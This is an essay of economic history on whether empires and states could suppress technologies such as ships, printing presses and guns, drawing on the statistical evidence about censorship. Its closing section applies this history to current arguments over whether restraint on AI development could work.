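Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa, and then it stopped sending them. Jared Diamond uses this to illustrate the effect of political unity. In his account, one court faction won a power struggle with another, and because China had a single government, one decision ended such voyages for the whole country. Columbus, by contrast, could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal had refused it.

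The struggle at the Ming court was largely about money. The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, kept the profits from foreign goods in the palace and left his officials to pay for the ships, as well as for his wars and building projects. By one estimate, the court made a gross profit of at least 700 percent when it resold foreign pepper in China. The emperor imprisoned some of the officials who complained. In 1435 a child inherited the throne, and the officials could end the programme in his name. When later emperors considered reviving it, officials obstructed them, on one occasion apparently by ordering the destruction of the old records.

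Nobody in this quarrel objected to large ships as such. The Ming officials cut off an expensive programme that only the state could pay for, much as the United States stopped sending people to the moon in 1972 without suppressing the rocket. Diamond's comparison with Columbus is still right that an explorer in a unified empire has only one government to ask for money. But losing a patron is different from facing a ban. A merchant with a use for big ships could have kept building them if the law had let him trade.

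The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, a generation before Zheng He's voyages began, and the ban lasted in one form or another until 1567. Foreign goods could enter legally only with the missions that foreign rulers sent to the court. This sea ban is a better test of imperial power than the end of the voyages, although it targeted piracy and private trade rather than any technology.

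For most of that time, the empire enforced the ban badly. Most of the smuggling cases it punished between 1368 and 1529 involved local officials or military officers. Coastal administrators wanted the business, so they persuaded the court to permit fishing, and merchants used the fishing boats as cover. A Korean who survived a shipwreck on the Chinese coast in the late fifteenth century reported that traders travelled abroad constantly and sold foreign products in public. By then the court had legalized coastal shipping in Fujian and Zhejiang. Chinese smugglers could often operate with only the local magistrate's tolerance, without needing a tolerant neighbouring government as Europe's ribbon weavers did.

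In the 1550s the government began to enforce the ban seriously. According to ArcGIS StoryMaps' *The Golden Age of the Wakō*, the merchant Wang Zhi had traded without trouble while patrols left cooperative traders alone, but enforcement ruined his business and he became a pirate. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) tested whether trade suppression caused piracy more generally by comparing coastal prefectures that were well suited to making silk, a major export, with those that were not. If the pirates were mostly merchants whom the ban had put out of work, attacks should have risen most where there was most trade to lose. Enforcement between 1550 and 1567 did lead to an increase 1.3 times greater in the prefectures better suited to silk. Overall, attacks rose from about one a year to about thirty, according to a summary by the Independent Institute,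 and the former merchants went back to trading once the court legalized it in 1567.

Some of this piracy might have happened anyway. Japanese silver became plentiful from the 1530s and Portuguese traders had arrived, so there was more to fight over by 1550, especially in the silk districts. But the silver and the silk were still there after 1567, when piracy fell, which suggests that enforcement was a major cause of it. (Ming generals had also beaten many of the pirates by then.)

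The court could therefore suppress trade along its own coast, but only for about seventeen years, and doing so led to something close to a war. Foreigners helped defeat the ban by buying Chinese goods. China had stopped building large ships, but no foreign navy was threatening to conquer it in the 1560s. The Ming's most dangerous enemies were the Mongols, whose capture of an emperor in 1449 gave officials another reason to spend money on the northern border rather than at sea. In this case, military rivalry made it harder to revive the fleets. Kung and Ma note that China abandoned its policy of self-sufficiency only much later, when conflict with the Western powers forced it to.

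The ban probably had some effect on shipbuilding. A smuggler wants a boat that can pass for a fishing boat, so merchants who traded illegally had little use for a vessel like Zheng He's. The court may therefore have discouraged very large ships without stopping the trade that would have paid for them.

### Printing in Arabic script

In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in Arabic characters in 1485, on pain of death, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The Ottomans wrote Turkish in the Arabic alphabet, so the ban would have covered almost everything a Muslim in Istanbul might want to read. It supposedly lasted until 1727, when Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a Hungarian convert to Islam, to open a press.

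Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, argues that the two edicts are a rumour that began in Europe. The historian Ann Blair, who taught Schwartz, retraces Schwartz's search for them in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz* (2023). The claim first appeared in 1584, about a century after the first supposed edict, in a book by André Thevet, a French friar who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. Schwartz could find only two of the four Ottoman decrees on printing that historians had mentioned, and neither was a ban. One was Müteferrika's permit. The other was a 1588 decree in which Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish.

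Thevet's own words also fit the usual account poorly. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reproduces the passage, in which Thevet dated Bayezid's edict to 1483 and described a ban on using printed books rather than on printing them. Pearse adds that a decree was valid only during the reign of the sultan who issued it. If so, even a genuine edict of Selim's would have lapsed when he died in 1520, so it could not explain the following two hundred years.

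Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, share the doubts about the edicts but believe that the sultans restricted printing anyway. The absence of the documents is weak evidence either way, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Jewish immigrants from Spain and Portugal opened a press in Istanbul in 1493, and Armenians had one by the 1560s, so the city had both the machines and people who could work them. Yet these groups printed in their own alphabets, and nobody opened a press for Turkish. Coşgel and colleagues also cite Ahmed's decree of 1727, which promised that the new technique would be "unveiled like a bride", as a sign that he was lifting a major restriction. But the decree is flowery, and the phrase could simply mean that printing was unfamiliar. More direct evidence comes from a sixteenth-century French traveller, quoted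 by Pearse, who reported that Jewish printers in the empire were not permitted to print in Turkish or Arabic, although that rule may have applied only to non-Muslims.

Coşgel and colleagues explain the restriction by the sultan's need for legitimacy. People paid their taxes more readily if they believed that he had a right to collect them, and religious scholars were the best at persuading them. The scholars' authority rested on teaching in person, and printed books would have let people learn without them. In the model, θ stands for how productively society uses the press, and θ = 1 means that it does not use it at all. The ruler's revenue is

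R = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

where S₀ is the surplus that society produces without the press, β₀ is a baseline for the share that the ruler can collect, and γ is negative if printing undermines his legitimacy. More printing makes the country richer but leaves the ruler with a smaller share.

Suppose full use of the press is θ = 4 and the ruler's revenue without it is 100. If γ is −0.5, full use would bring him about 89, but restricting the press to θ = 2 would bring him 121. He would then allow some printing and forbid the most subversive kinds, as many European rulers did. If γ is below −1, any printing reduces his revenue, so he suppresses it. Coşgel and colleagues think the sultans were in this position, whereas the kings of Western Europe had found sources of support outside the Church by the time Gutenberg built his press.

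The same reasoning explains why the sultans welcomed guns. Their elite infantry, the Janissaries, began using firearms within a few decades of when the Ottomans first encountered them in the 1380s. Soldiers with guns won territory and were better at collecting taxes.

Political fragmentation plays only a small part in this explanation. Coşgel and colleagues mention that suppressing the press would have been harder in Europe because printers could move to another state, but their main cause would operate even without other states. The Ottoman Empire is also an odd example of a government without rivals, since it fought the Habsburgs, Venice and Persia for centuries. Those wars may help to explain why it adopted guns so quickly, but they did not force it to print books, perhaps because nobody expected printing to help win wars. If the sultans did restrict printing, they did so for more than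 two hundred years while their worst enemies were using it.

Another possibility is that few people wanted printed books. If a ban had been holding back eager readers, Müteferrika should have done well, but he printed only 17 titles before he fell ill in 1743, and the whole industry produced 33 in the eighteenth century. His permit excluded religious works, which might have sold best. Yet after the government lifted that exclusion in 1802, religious works made up only 22 percent of the books that six new presses published in the decade after 1831. Historians put Ottoman literacy at 2 or 3 percent as late as 1800, compared with 10 to 30 percent in sixteenth-century Western Europe. But printing helped raise literacy in Europe, so low demand may have been partly a result of the delay in adopting it.

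Copyists may also have kept the press out without an edict. Count Marsigli, an Italian who lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner of war in the late seventeenth century, denied that the Turks had any law against printing. He said they wanted to protect the livelihood of Istanbul's copyists, whose number he put at an improbable ninety thousand. This would be the kind of resistance Mokyr describes, by skilled workers with an income to lose.

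But not everyone in the traditional book trades opposed printing. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, finds that religious scholars and calligraphers did much of the work of early Ottoman printing. The 1727 decree appointed three judges and the head of a dervish lodge to oversee the proofreading, and senior judges revived the press after Müteferrika's death. According to Coşgel and colleagues, the scholars had already lost much of their standing by 1727, when this evidence starts, so it doesn't show how they would have treated a press in 1500.

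Whatever limited printing in the Ottoman Empire did not stop it entirely. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes block-printed tax receipts in Arabic script from the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them. A Christian press in Aleppo also printed religious books in Arabic from 1706 to 1711. The permit of 1727 owed something to a foreign example, since Müteferrika's partner, Sait Efendi, had seen printing in Paris when his father was ambassador there. Even so, Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic within the empire to the nineteenth century.

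### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock muskets to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from the Japanese government ministry MLIT. Guns became important in the civil wars that ended with the Tokugawa shoguns ruling the whole country. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese then returned to swords and lived almost entirely without guns for more than two centuries. The story appealed to people who hoped that the world might give up nuclear weapons, and both sides of the American gun control debate still repeat it.

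Japanese historians have rejected the claim that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, summarizes their findings in English. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took power, did order peasants to hand over their weapons, including guns. But his officials were mainly interested in swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Peasants kept their guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar, deer and monkeys. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, they had more than 1,000, while the warriors had 200. One group of mountain villages with 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

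Samurai Archives cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in the country at any given time. It also reports that David Howell, a historian who has studied guns in the villages, believes country people came to see them as farm equipment rather than weapons. The authorities seem to have accepted this view even when they had reason to be nervous. After peasants in the southwest fought a large rebellion with guns in 1637 and 1638, the lord of one domain confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his replacement returned them in 1639.

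The Japanese did largely stop shooting at each other. Unity helped, because a single government could settle boundary disputes between lords and punish violence between villages. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Peace also made guns less necessary, since villagers no longer had to defend themselves against raiders. Lords and peasants seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other, and when protesters brought guns, they fired them as signals. Much of the control was local, as villages kept track of who had a gun and could refuse permission to anyone they distrusted. One village took a gun away from a man it considered selfish.

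Isolation probably explains why Japan's guns improved so little. The shogunate restricted gunmaking but kept gunsmiths working for itself, and it did not have to hold back generals desperate for better weapons. This fits well with Hoffman's explanation that the shoguns had nobody left to fight. A Dutch trader who visited in the early nineteenth century watched a procession with a great number of matchlocks, a type of gun that European armies had abandoned about a century earlier.

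The shogunate's rules on ships were closer to a real ban on technology. In 1635 the shogunate prohibited large vessels, although it soon exempted merchant ships. It lifted the ban within months after American warships arrived in 1853. The shogun and the lords then began to buy and copy Western ships, artillery and rifles, partly out of fear of the foreigners and increasingly out of fear of each other. In 1868 an alliance of domains with modern rifles overthrew the shogunate.

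The change also had domestic causes. Gun control had weakened earlier in the nineteenth century, as growing numbers of landless people became outlaws and acquired guns illegally. From the 1840s, villagers who feared them began to treat their own guns as weapons again. Old matchlocks were enough for farmers to deal with outlaws, however, and the government wanted the latest weapons only when it faced a foreign navy.

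Of the three cases, Japan best supports the idea that outside rivals matter. Its weapons hardly changed for two centuries while no foreign power threatened it, then changed within a few years once one did. But the shoguns ruled only one of several states in East Asia, so Japan's safety had depended on distance and on neighbours who did not want to invade, as well as on unity.

### How far restraint reached and how long it lasted

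| Restraint | Duration | Reach inside the country | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming state voyages | From 1433 | Complete, since only the court paid for them | The court never resumed them |
| Ming sea ban | 1371–1567 | Poor, except in the 1550s and 1560s | Piracy and lobbying by coastal provinces |
| Ottoman printing in Turkish | About 1493–1727 | Nearly complete, with presses in other alphabets | A permit, after changes at home and a foreign example |
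| Japanese guns | About 1638–1853 | Many owners, few shootings, little new technology | Disorder at home, then American warships |

The start dates for the restraints on printing and guns are approximate, because neither restraint began with a single law. The first Istanbul press opened in 1493, and the last big rebellion in which Japanese peasants used guns ended in 1638.

These restraints each lasted about two centuries, except the end of the voyages, which was permanent. Yet England, with rivals all around it, kept its ban on the gig mill for 258 years. The decisive pressure to end imperial restraints usually came from inside the country. In Japan it came from foreign warships, but in the other cases foreigners mattered mostly as customers or examples.

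An empire's size is also a poor guide to how well it could control its own subjects. The Ming court easily stopped voyages that it was paying for itself, but it failed to stop private trade when thousands of people wanted to trade and its own officials were willing to help them. A government could probably control printing more easily, because a press needed costly type, skilled workers and customers, and there were few presses to watch. The Qing frightened writers with their literary inquisition, but that is not evidence that they could find every illegal boat.

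None of these states suppressed a general-purpose technology. Printing comes closest, since schools, courts, merchants and governments can all use it. But the Ottomans allowed presses in other alphabets, let in printed books from Europe, and may have gone without Turkish printing partly because so few people could read. Guns had too narrow a range of uses to qualify, and the Ming stopped a fleet and, for a while, a trade, rather than a technology. Song emperors had earlier let both printing and the magnetic compass spread. None of the three standard examples combines an empire with no serious rivals, a technology that could transform most of its economy, and subjects who badly wanted to use it, so none is a proper test of the second step.

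## What the statistical studies show

Famous cases such as the ribbon loom and the Ming fleets may not be typical. Economists have tried to get around this by comparing large numbers of authors, officials and cities before and after an act of suppression, or before and after a town gained the right to govern itself. Most of these studies are about books and careers rather than machines, and many are about the Catholic Church.

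### The Index and the printers

In 1544 the University of Paris issued the first formal index, a list of forbidden books and authors. Louvain followed in 1546, Venice in 1549 and Rome in 1559. The first Roman list condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half of them contained nothing against religion but were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Rome considered its revised index of 1564 binding on everyone, but it needed governments to enforce it. Portugal, Bavaria and the southern Netherlands adopted it, France and most of Germany did not, and the Spanish Inquisition kept its own list. The Church was therefore trying to suppress books in a market that crossed borders it did not control.

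Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2023), in *Freedom of the Press?*, a draft paper, matched the names of 2,118 forbidden authors to a catalogue of 709,986 editions from 1452 to 1650. For each author, they recorded whether anyone had printed his work in a given city in a given decade. They then looked at cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued an index and calculated

effect = (change for forbidden authors) − (change for other authors)

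The subtraction removes the effect of events such as a war or a paper shortage, which would have reduced printing for everyone. Measured over three decades on either side, the Paris index lowered the chance that a given city would print a forbidden author in a given decade by 1.5 percentage points. That chance was 6.6 percent before 1544, so it fell by about 23 percent. The number of editions fell by about a third, though that estimate is less certain. Most of the other indexes also reduced printing, but the Portuguese one had no clear effect.

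Printers suffered as well. Where the effect is clear, those who had published authors later placed on an index became 30 to 50 percent less likely to print anything. Some seem to have gone out of business.

The main weakness is that the censors chose authors who were causing trouble at the time, and public interest in them might have faded anyway. Forbidden and other authors followed similar trends before the Paris index, which is reassuring, but not before the Parma index. The catalogue also contains only editions known today, so if officials burned every copy of a book, it would look as if nobody had printed it.

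Comparing printing before and after a ban also misses suppression that had already succeeded. The estimated effect of the Spanish index of 1551 is a drop of only 0.2 percentage points, because Spanish printers were already avoiding forbidden authors and hardly ever printed the leading Protestants. The Inquisition had been prosecuting heretics in Spain since the late fifteenth century.

### Whether forbidden printing moved abroad

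If the argument about exit is right, printers in the next state will take over the business when one state forbids an author. Becker and colleagues estimated separate effects for cities inside and outside the state that issued each index. The table shows their estimates for three early indexes, divided by the chance of printing beforehand.

| Index | Change inside the state | Change outside it |
|---|---|---|
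| Paris, 1544 | −32% | −20% |
| Louvain, 1546 | −69% | −15% |
| Venice, 1549 | −94% | −20% |

Borders clearly mattered, since an index was most effective at home. But if the work had simply moved, forbidden authors should have appeared in more foreign cities, and they appeared in fewer. (The paper concludes that indexes worked only within the issuing state, which is stronger than its own estimates allow.)

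One possible reason is that the neighbours were issuing their own bans. Louvain published its index two years after Paris, so some of the apparent foreign effect of the Paris index may be due to Louvain's. Foreign printers also needed customers. Reading Religion's *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* mentions two Antwerp printers who exported books to Spain and knew that market well but could not get around the tighter censorship of the late 1550s.

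Some printers may have obeyed out of conviction. Becker and colleagues used the share of nearby places named after saints as a rough measure of piety. In the more pious half of cities, the Paris index reduced the chance of printing by about 34 percent. In the rest, the estimated reduction was 13 percent, but this estimate is uncertain. Religious influence of this kind is closer to what Hume meant by authority than to government power, and it could cross borders.

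A few cities may still have taken over the business. The estimates in the table measure whether a city printed an author at all, not how many copies or editions it produced. If ten cities dropped an author and Geneva printed ten times as many of his books, the table would show a large loss even though readers had as many books as before. The American publisher George Putnam, who wrote a history of Church censorship, thought censors in Paris had driven printing to Lyon and Holland. The data do not rule this out, but they make it unlikely that most cities near Paris gained from its ban.

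There is some evidence that people moved too. Using data on 32,156 notable Europeans, mostly from Wikipedia, Becker and colleagues found that cities that printed more forbidden books received more famous immigrants in the next decade. The relationship is weak. Ten percent more forbidden books went with about 0.4 percent more immigrants, and a city's tolerance might explain both.

Rivalry between states could even encourage censorship, because a small state may suppress something just to please a powerful neighbour. Venice had very little censorship until 1547, when a sudden change in the European balance of power altered its relationship with the Papal State. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano) uses this change to compare Venetian printers who had specialized in transgressive books with those who had not.

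### What Italy lost

An index can also discourage people from writing forbidden books. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, tried to measure this for members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in the period 1470–1539 but only 27 in 1680–1749. In Great Britain and Ireland, the median rose from 77 to 210 and then fell to 137 over the same time.

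The Church censored only 5 to 11 percent of these Italian scholars, but those it censored were among the most prolific. The median censored author had about 32 times as many publications as the median author overall in the earliest period, and about six times as many in the last. Blasutto and de la Croix think the gap narrowed because talented people switched to safer subjects. Michelangelo Ricci, a capable mathematician in seventeenth-century Rome, gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law.

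To estimate what would have happened without censorship, they built a model with two kinds of books, compliant and revolutionary. Each generation reads what the previous one left and writes new books based on the best of it. Printers then publish whichever kind is worth more. If m is the share of revolutionary books and the Church removes a fraction β of them, the share in the next generation, m′, is given by

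m′/(1 − m′) = (1 − β) × [m/(1 − m)]²

The square appears because when revolutionary books are common, they are already better and readers find more of them. The model therefore has a tipping point. Without censorship, revolutionary books eventually take over if their share starts above 50 percent and die out if it starts below. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that β was 18 percent, which raises the tipping point to 55 percent, and that the share before censorship was about 52 percent, between the two tipping points. The table shows the formula's results from a starting share of 51.5 percent.

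| Period | Revolutionary share, no censorship | Revolutionary share, β = 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

In this model, a ban that misses four-fifths of its targets can still change the direction of a whole culture, because each generation has less to build on. Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that without censorship, the average log of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher by 1680–1749 (27 to 59 percent under different assumptions). The log would have risen from 4.2 to 6.0, or roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar. About half of the effect comes from the shift to safer work. Removing the fall in Italian incomes would have raised the average log by only 12 percent.

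The size of this effect depends heavily on the model. If Italy had started further from the tipping point, the same censorship would have mattered less. The model does roughly reproduce the difference in output between censored and other authors, which was not used to fit it. It also follows the British figures fairly well once the starting level of knowledge is lowered and censorship is set to zero. But the model does not treat foreign books separately, so it cannot show whether Italians could replace what the Church removed with imports from Leiden or London.

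Italy was divided into several states, which the Church had to avoid offending too much, but the censored authors still came fairly evenly from all over the peninsula. Scholarship declined in Italy despite these internal divisions, but because Europe was also divided, it could flourish in Britain. This fits Mokyr's relay quite well, but it isn't evidence that suppressed Italian work moved north, since British scholars may have been writing about things that no Italian had tried to publish.

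### Persecution under the Qing

The emperors of the Qing dynasty were Manchus, and after conquering China in 1644 they distrusted the educated Chinese who staffed their government. For more than a century they prosecuted scholars for what they wrote or were suspected of thinking, in what historians call the literary inquisition. The rules were vague and changed with the emperor's mood. Officials arrested Wang Xihou and 21 members of his family because he had compiled a dictionary that illegally printed in full the characters in the names of Confucius and the early Qing emperors. Fang Bao went to jail for a preface he had not written. A man could also get into trouble for owning a suspect book or failing to report one, and scholars denounced each other over old grudges.

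Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, collected 88 inquisition cases between 1661 and 1788 and matched them to the victims' home regions. Officials normally served far from home, but their families and reputations stayed there, so bad news about a victim would have had the most effect in his home region. Koyama and Xue then used records of 1,898 officials who had entered government through the examinations to compare provinces before and after their first case with provinces that had not had one.

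In the main estimate, a province produced about 3.5 fewer such officials per decade after a persecution case, compared with an average of about six. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions between 1.8 and 4.4. The persecutions did not tend to follow rebellions or natural disasters, which might otherwise have explained the fall.

The damage seems to have lasted. Men preparing for the higher examinations often worked as local teachers, so a fall in candidates also reduced the number of teachers. Among people aged 80 or over in the 1982 census, illiteracy was 2.25 to 4 percentage points higher in prefectures that had experienced a case. *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama 2019), a later version of the research, found that repression reduced the number of local charities by 38 percent in an average prefecture.

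The weakest part of the 2015 study is its outcome measure, the number of officials from each province. That number could fall because fewer men took the examinations, because successful candidates avoided government, or because the emperor stopped trusting people from that province. Some of the men who stayed away may have gone into trade, but Koyama and Xue had no data on that. If the persecutions frightened scholars in every province, though, comparing provinces would understate the total effect.

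The most useful result for the claim about empires is that a government could change behaviour over large areas by punishing a few people as examples. The Qing did not need to find every forbidden book, because frightened scholars policed themselves and one another. This may explain how the same type of government that failed to catch Ming smugglers, who could bribe magistrates, could intimidate writers. Scholars could not easily tell which of their sentences would be treated as crimes.

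However, the study compares parts of one empire, so it does not show that the persecution would have been less effective in a divided China. The Italian evidence suggests that talented people can also turn to safer careers in a region with many governments. The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared, because one study counts officials and the other counts publications.

### Self-governing cities

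Serafinelli and Tabellini (2022), in *Creativity over time and space*, studied freedom rather than suppression. They collected the places of birth and death of 21,906 people who became famous in the arts, scholarship, science or business between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries. They then examined what happened when a city became a commune, a city whose local government had some independence from kings, bishops and lords. Communes typically protected trade and personal freedom, and they attracted religious and political exiles.

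In the century when a city became a commune, births of famous creative people per 1,000 inhabitants rose by about a quarter of the average, and they rose further in the next century. The number of famous people moving from one city to another almost doubled when the destination became a commune. Changes in population and wages did not predict creativity in general, so growing wealth alone probably does not explain why these cities were creative.

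Creative cities may have been better at winning their freedom. To address this, Serafinelli and Tabellini used waves of self-government in the surrounding region, which often began when an outside ruler was weak. A city was more likely to become a commune if its neighbours did, whatever its own talents. With this method, the estimated increase in births of notable creative people was equal to almost half the average. The method works only if the regional wave did not affect creativity in some other way, for example by bringing new trade or ideas.

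The early data are also thin. More cities became communes in the twelfth century than in any other, but the records contain only 45 births of famous creative people from that century, compared with 15,027 from the nineteenth. Modern internet users decided who was famous enough to include.

Stasavage (2014) found that autonomous cities lost their growth advantage after about a century, while Serafinelli and Tabellini found that births of creative people kept rising. Both findings could be true because the studies measure different things, and a city could go on producing painters after its merchants had closed their trades to newcomers. Serafinelli and Tabellini assume that the effect of becoming a commune stays constant from the second century after the change, so they could have missed a later decline. They do find that the most creative cities lose their position more often than the largest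 cities do, which is consistent with Cardwell's law.

A commune could govern itself without being an independent state. English towns ran many of their own affairs under a king who was strong enough to keep them from becoming independent. The results therefore support local freedom more directly than they support political fragmentation, although fragmentation often gave cities the chance to win that freedom. The towns of northern Italy, for example, gained theirs while the emperor and the pope were fighting.

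### One Europe and one China

Very few studies compare whole regions. Ko, Koyama and Sng first compare the number of states in Europe and China in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2014), a draft of an article published in 2018. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 by 1300. China had fewer than 80 in total between AD 1 and 1800, and a single government ruled it for 1,007 of those years. They attribute the difference to the direction of attack. Nomads from the northern steppe severely threatened all of China, and even Guangzhou in the far south was almost as close to the steppe as Vienna was. A large empire was the best defence against one powerful enemy. Europe had weaker enemies on several sides, which one capital could not handle efficiently.

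In the model in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, unity spared China expensive competition between states, so its taxes were lower and its population grew faster in peacetime. But when an invasion broke through, the whole country suffered. The paper compares these predictions with evidence on wars, the location of capitals, taxes and population. None of this evidence concerns bans on technology, so the results cannot show whether an emperor could stop a technology more easily than a king could.

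The statistical studies suggest another way for a unified empire to fall behind. When population collapses, some techniques stop being profitable, and people may abandon and forget them. Two regions with the same average population could end up with different levels of technology if one had more disasters. A historian who saw technology stagnate in a unified China might blame suppression when the real cause was population loss from an invasion.

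These explanations are hard to tell apart because there are so few independent cases. Europe's 114 states shared a religion, copied each other's laws and inherited their borders from earlier states, so they are not 114 separate tests of the effects of division. China's thousand years of unity are not independent observations either. For this question, Europe is close to a single case, and so is China. The two differed in their neighbours, religion, coal, family structure and much else, and with only two cases, each difference fits the outcome equally well. Earlier history helps little because, as Koyama notes, a large empire arose only once in Europe.

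Studies of cities and authors have many observations but cover few bans. Becker and colleagues have 1,510,705 observations for the Paris index alone, but each is an author in a city in a decade, and all of them concern the same ban. They allow a fairly precise estimate of what followed that one ban. The separate indexes were not independent either, since the Munich index of 1582 reproduced the Roman one and added more names.

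A better test would measure the same outcome under the same kind of ban in a divided region and a unified one. The study by Becker and colleagues comes closest because it separates cities inside a state from those outside it, but it includes no unified empire for comparison.

### Books and machines

Economists study books partly because books are easy to count. An early title page usually gives an author, a city and a year, and librarians have spent centuries cataloguing early books. The Church also published dated lists of books it wanted to suppress. There is no comparable record for machines. Historians have a count of Basel's ribbon looms for 1670, but an equivalent study of looms would need counts for hundreds of towns in every decade, along with the date of each town's ban. Weavers who used the loom illegally also had good reason to avoid being counted.

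These studies come closest to evidence about machines when Serafinelli and Tabellini compare their data with a list of 747 British mechanics and engineers. Places that produced more famous creative people also produced more patents and more of the mechanics who were not famous enough to be in the main data. This suggests that creativity in art and science went together with practical skill, but the comparison does not test whether a ban could have stopped either.

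Bans on machines may have worked better or worse than bans on books. If an index of banned books could reduce printing even in nearby foreign cities, a ban on a heavy machine might have worked better, because the machine is harder to move. But a king lost little to his rivals by suppressing a book of theology, so he was probably under less pressure to lift the ban than if he had banned a profitable loom or a better gun.

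## The case that AI restraint would fail or need a world police power

Governments expect AI to bring them wealth and military strength, so they could lose far more by giving it up than they did by banning a book of theology. Opponents of AI restraint (a decision to slow, cap or stop the development of more capable AI systems) think a ban would fail if it left out any country able to build advanced AI, because that country would go ahead and the others would have to follow, as happened with local bans in Europe. They also think that somebody would need the power to enforce a worldwide ban everywhere, and that this power could be as dangerous as the technology.

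Only some of the people who make this case mention European history. Human Progress used Ming China as a warning in an article opposing the AI pause that Elon Musk and thousands of others called for in March 2023. The article argues that the Ming chose stability over innovation while Europe pulled ahead, and that a pause could similarly set the United States back by decades. Its main evidence is the end of Zheng He's voyages and the ban on private sea trade. Both are weaker examples than the article assumes, because the court itself funded the voyages and merchants widely ignored the trade ban. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Today's Tech War Needs Yesterday's History* also cites both China and Europe, but it criticizes the American policy of withholding technology from China. According to Caixin Global's *Nobel Prize Winner Joel Mokyr on AI, Innovation and the Uneasy Bond* (2025), Mokyr still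 credits Europe's success partly to thinkers' ability to escape persecution, and he is optimistic about AI.

The more influential versions start from competition between countries today. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His example, in *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, is the arrival of American steam warships in Japan in 1853. He believes people can still influence who develops a technology and what they use it for first, and he wants international governance of AI.

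Dafoe's argument would hold even if Jones and Mokyr were wrong about why Europe got rich, because it only requires that a country with the technology can outcompete or threaten a country without it.

### Whether someone always builds it

Barnett and colleagues go further than Dafoe, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. Part of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues think language models fit this pattern too. They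 estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

This is good evidence that stopping one inventor achieves little. If the council of Danzig really had the inventor of the ribbon loom strangled, it probably delayed the loom by a few years at most. But no government was trying to stop everyone who might invent the telephone, so these cases cannot show what would have happened if one had. Inventors who need more equipment are also easier to find. A government could more easily find a company training something like GPT-4 in 2022 than it could find two young chemists with a bath of molten salt.

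The rest of their evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. But the Aztecs lacked the steel, guns and ocean-going ships that the Spanish had, though they might have developed them eventually. Evidence that societies converge over thousands of years does little to show whether governments could hold back a technology for thirty.

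Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, doubts that societies converge this reliably. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The ancient Greeks built a geared computer to track the heavens, and nobody made anything similarly complex for about 1,500 years. These examples count against the idea that people always use whatever technology is available. But nobody had banned the wheel, so they don't show that a government can keep a useful technology out.

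### Quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable

Barnett and colleagues claim only that bans fail for technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and have no good substitute. This lets them explain exceptions such as human cloning, whose benefits would come slowly, and nuclear power, which countries could restrict because they had coal and gas.

Drago objects that the essay narrows its claim partway through. It first says that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but ends by saying this only of technologies that give a decisive advantage. He also thinks nothing could prove the claim wrong, since its defenders can always say that a technology somebody managed to stop was not decisive enough. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but a more careful version of the claim could be tested by grading the advantages of many technologies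 before looking at which bans held.

The European record suggests that an advantage would have to be very large to pass such a test. The ribbon loom multiplied a weaver's output at once, but the imperial ban lasted 64 years in Prussia. The loom gave states no military advantage, however, and the evidence for the claim is stronger for weapons. Indian states quickly bought the latest European guns, and Japan lifted its ban on large ships within months of seeing American ones.

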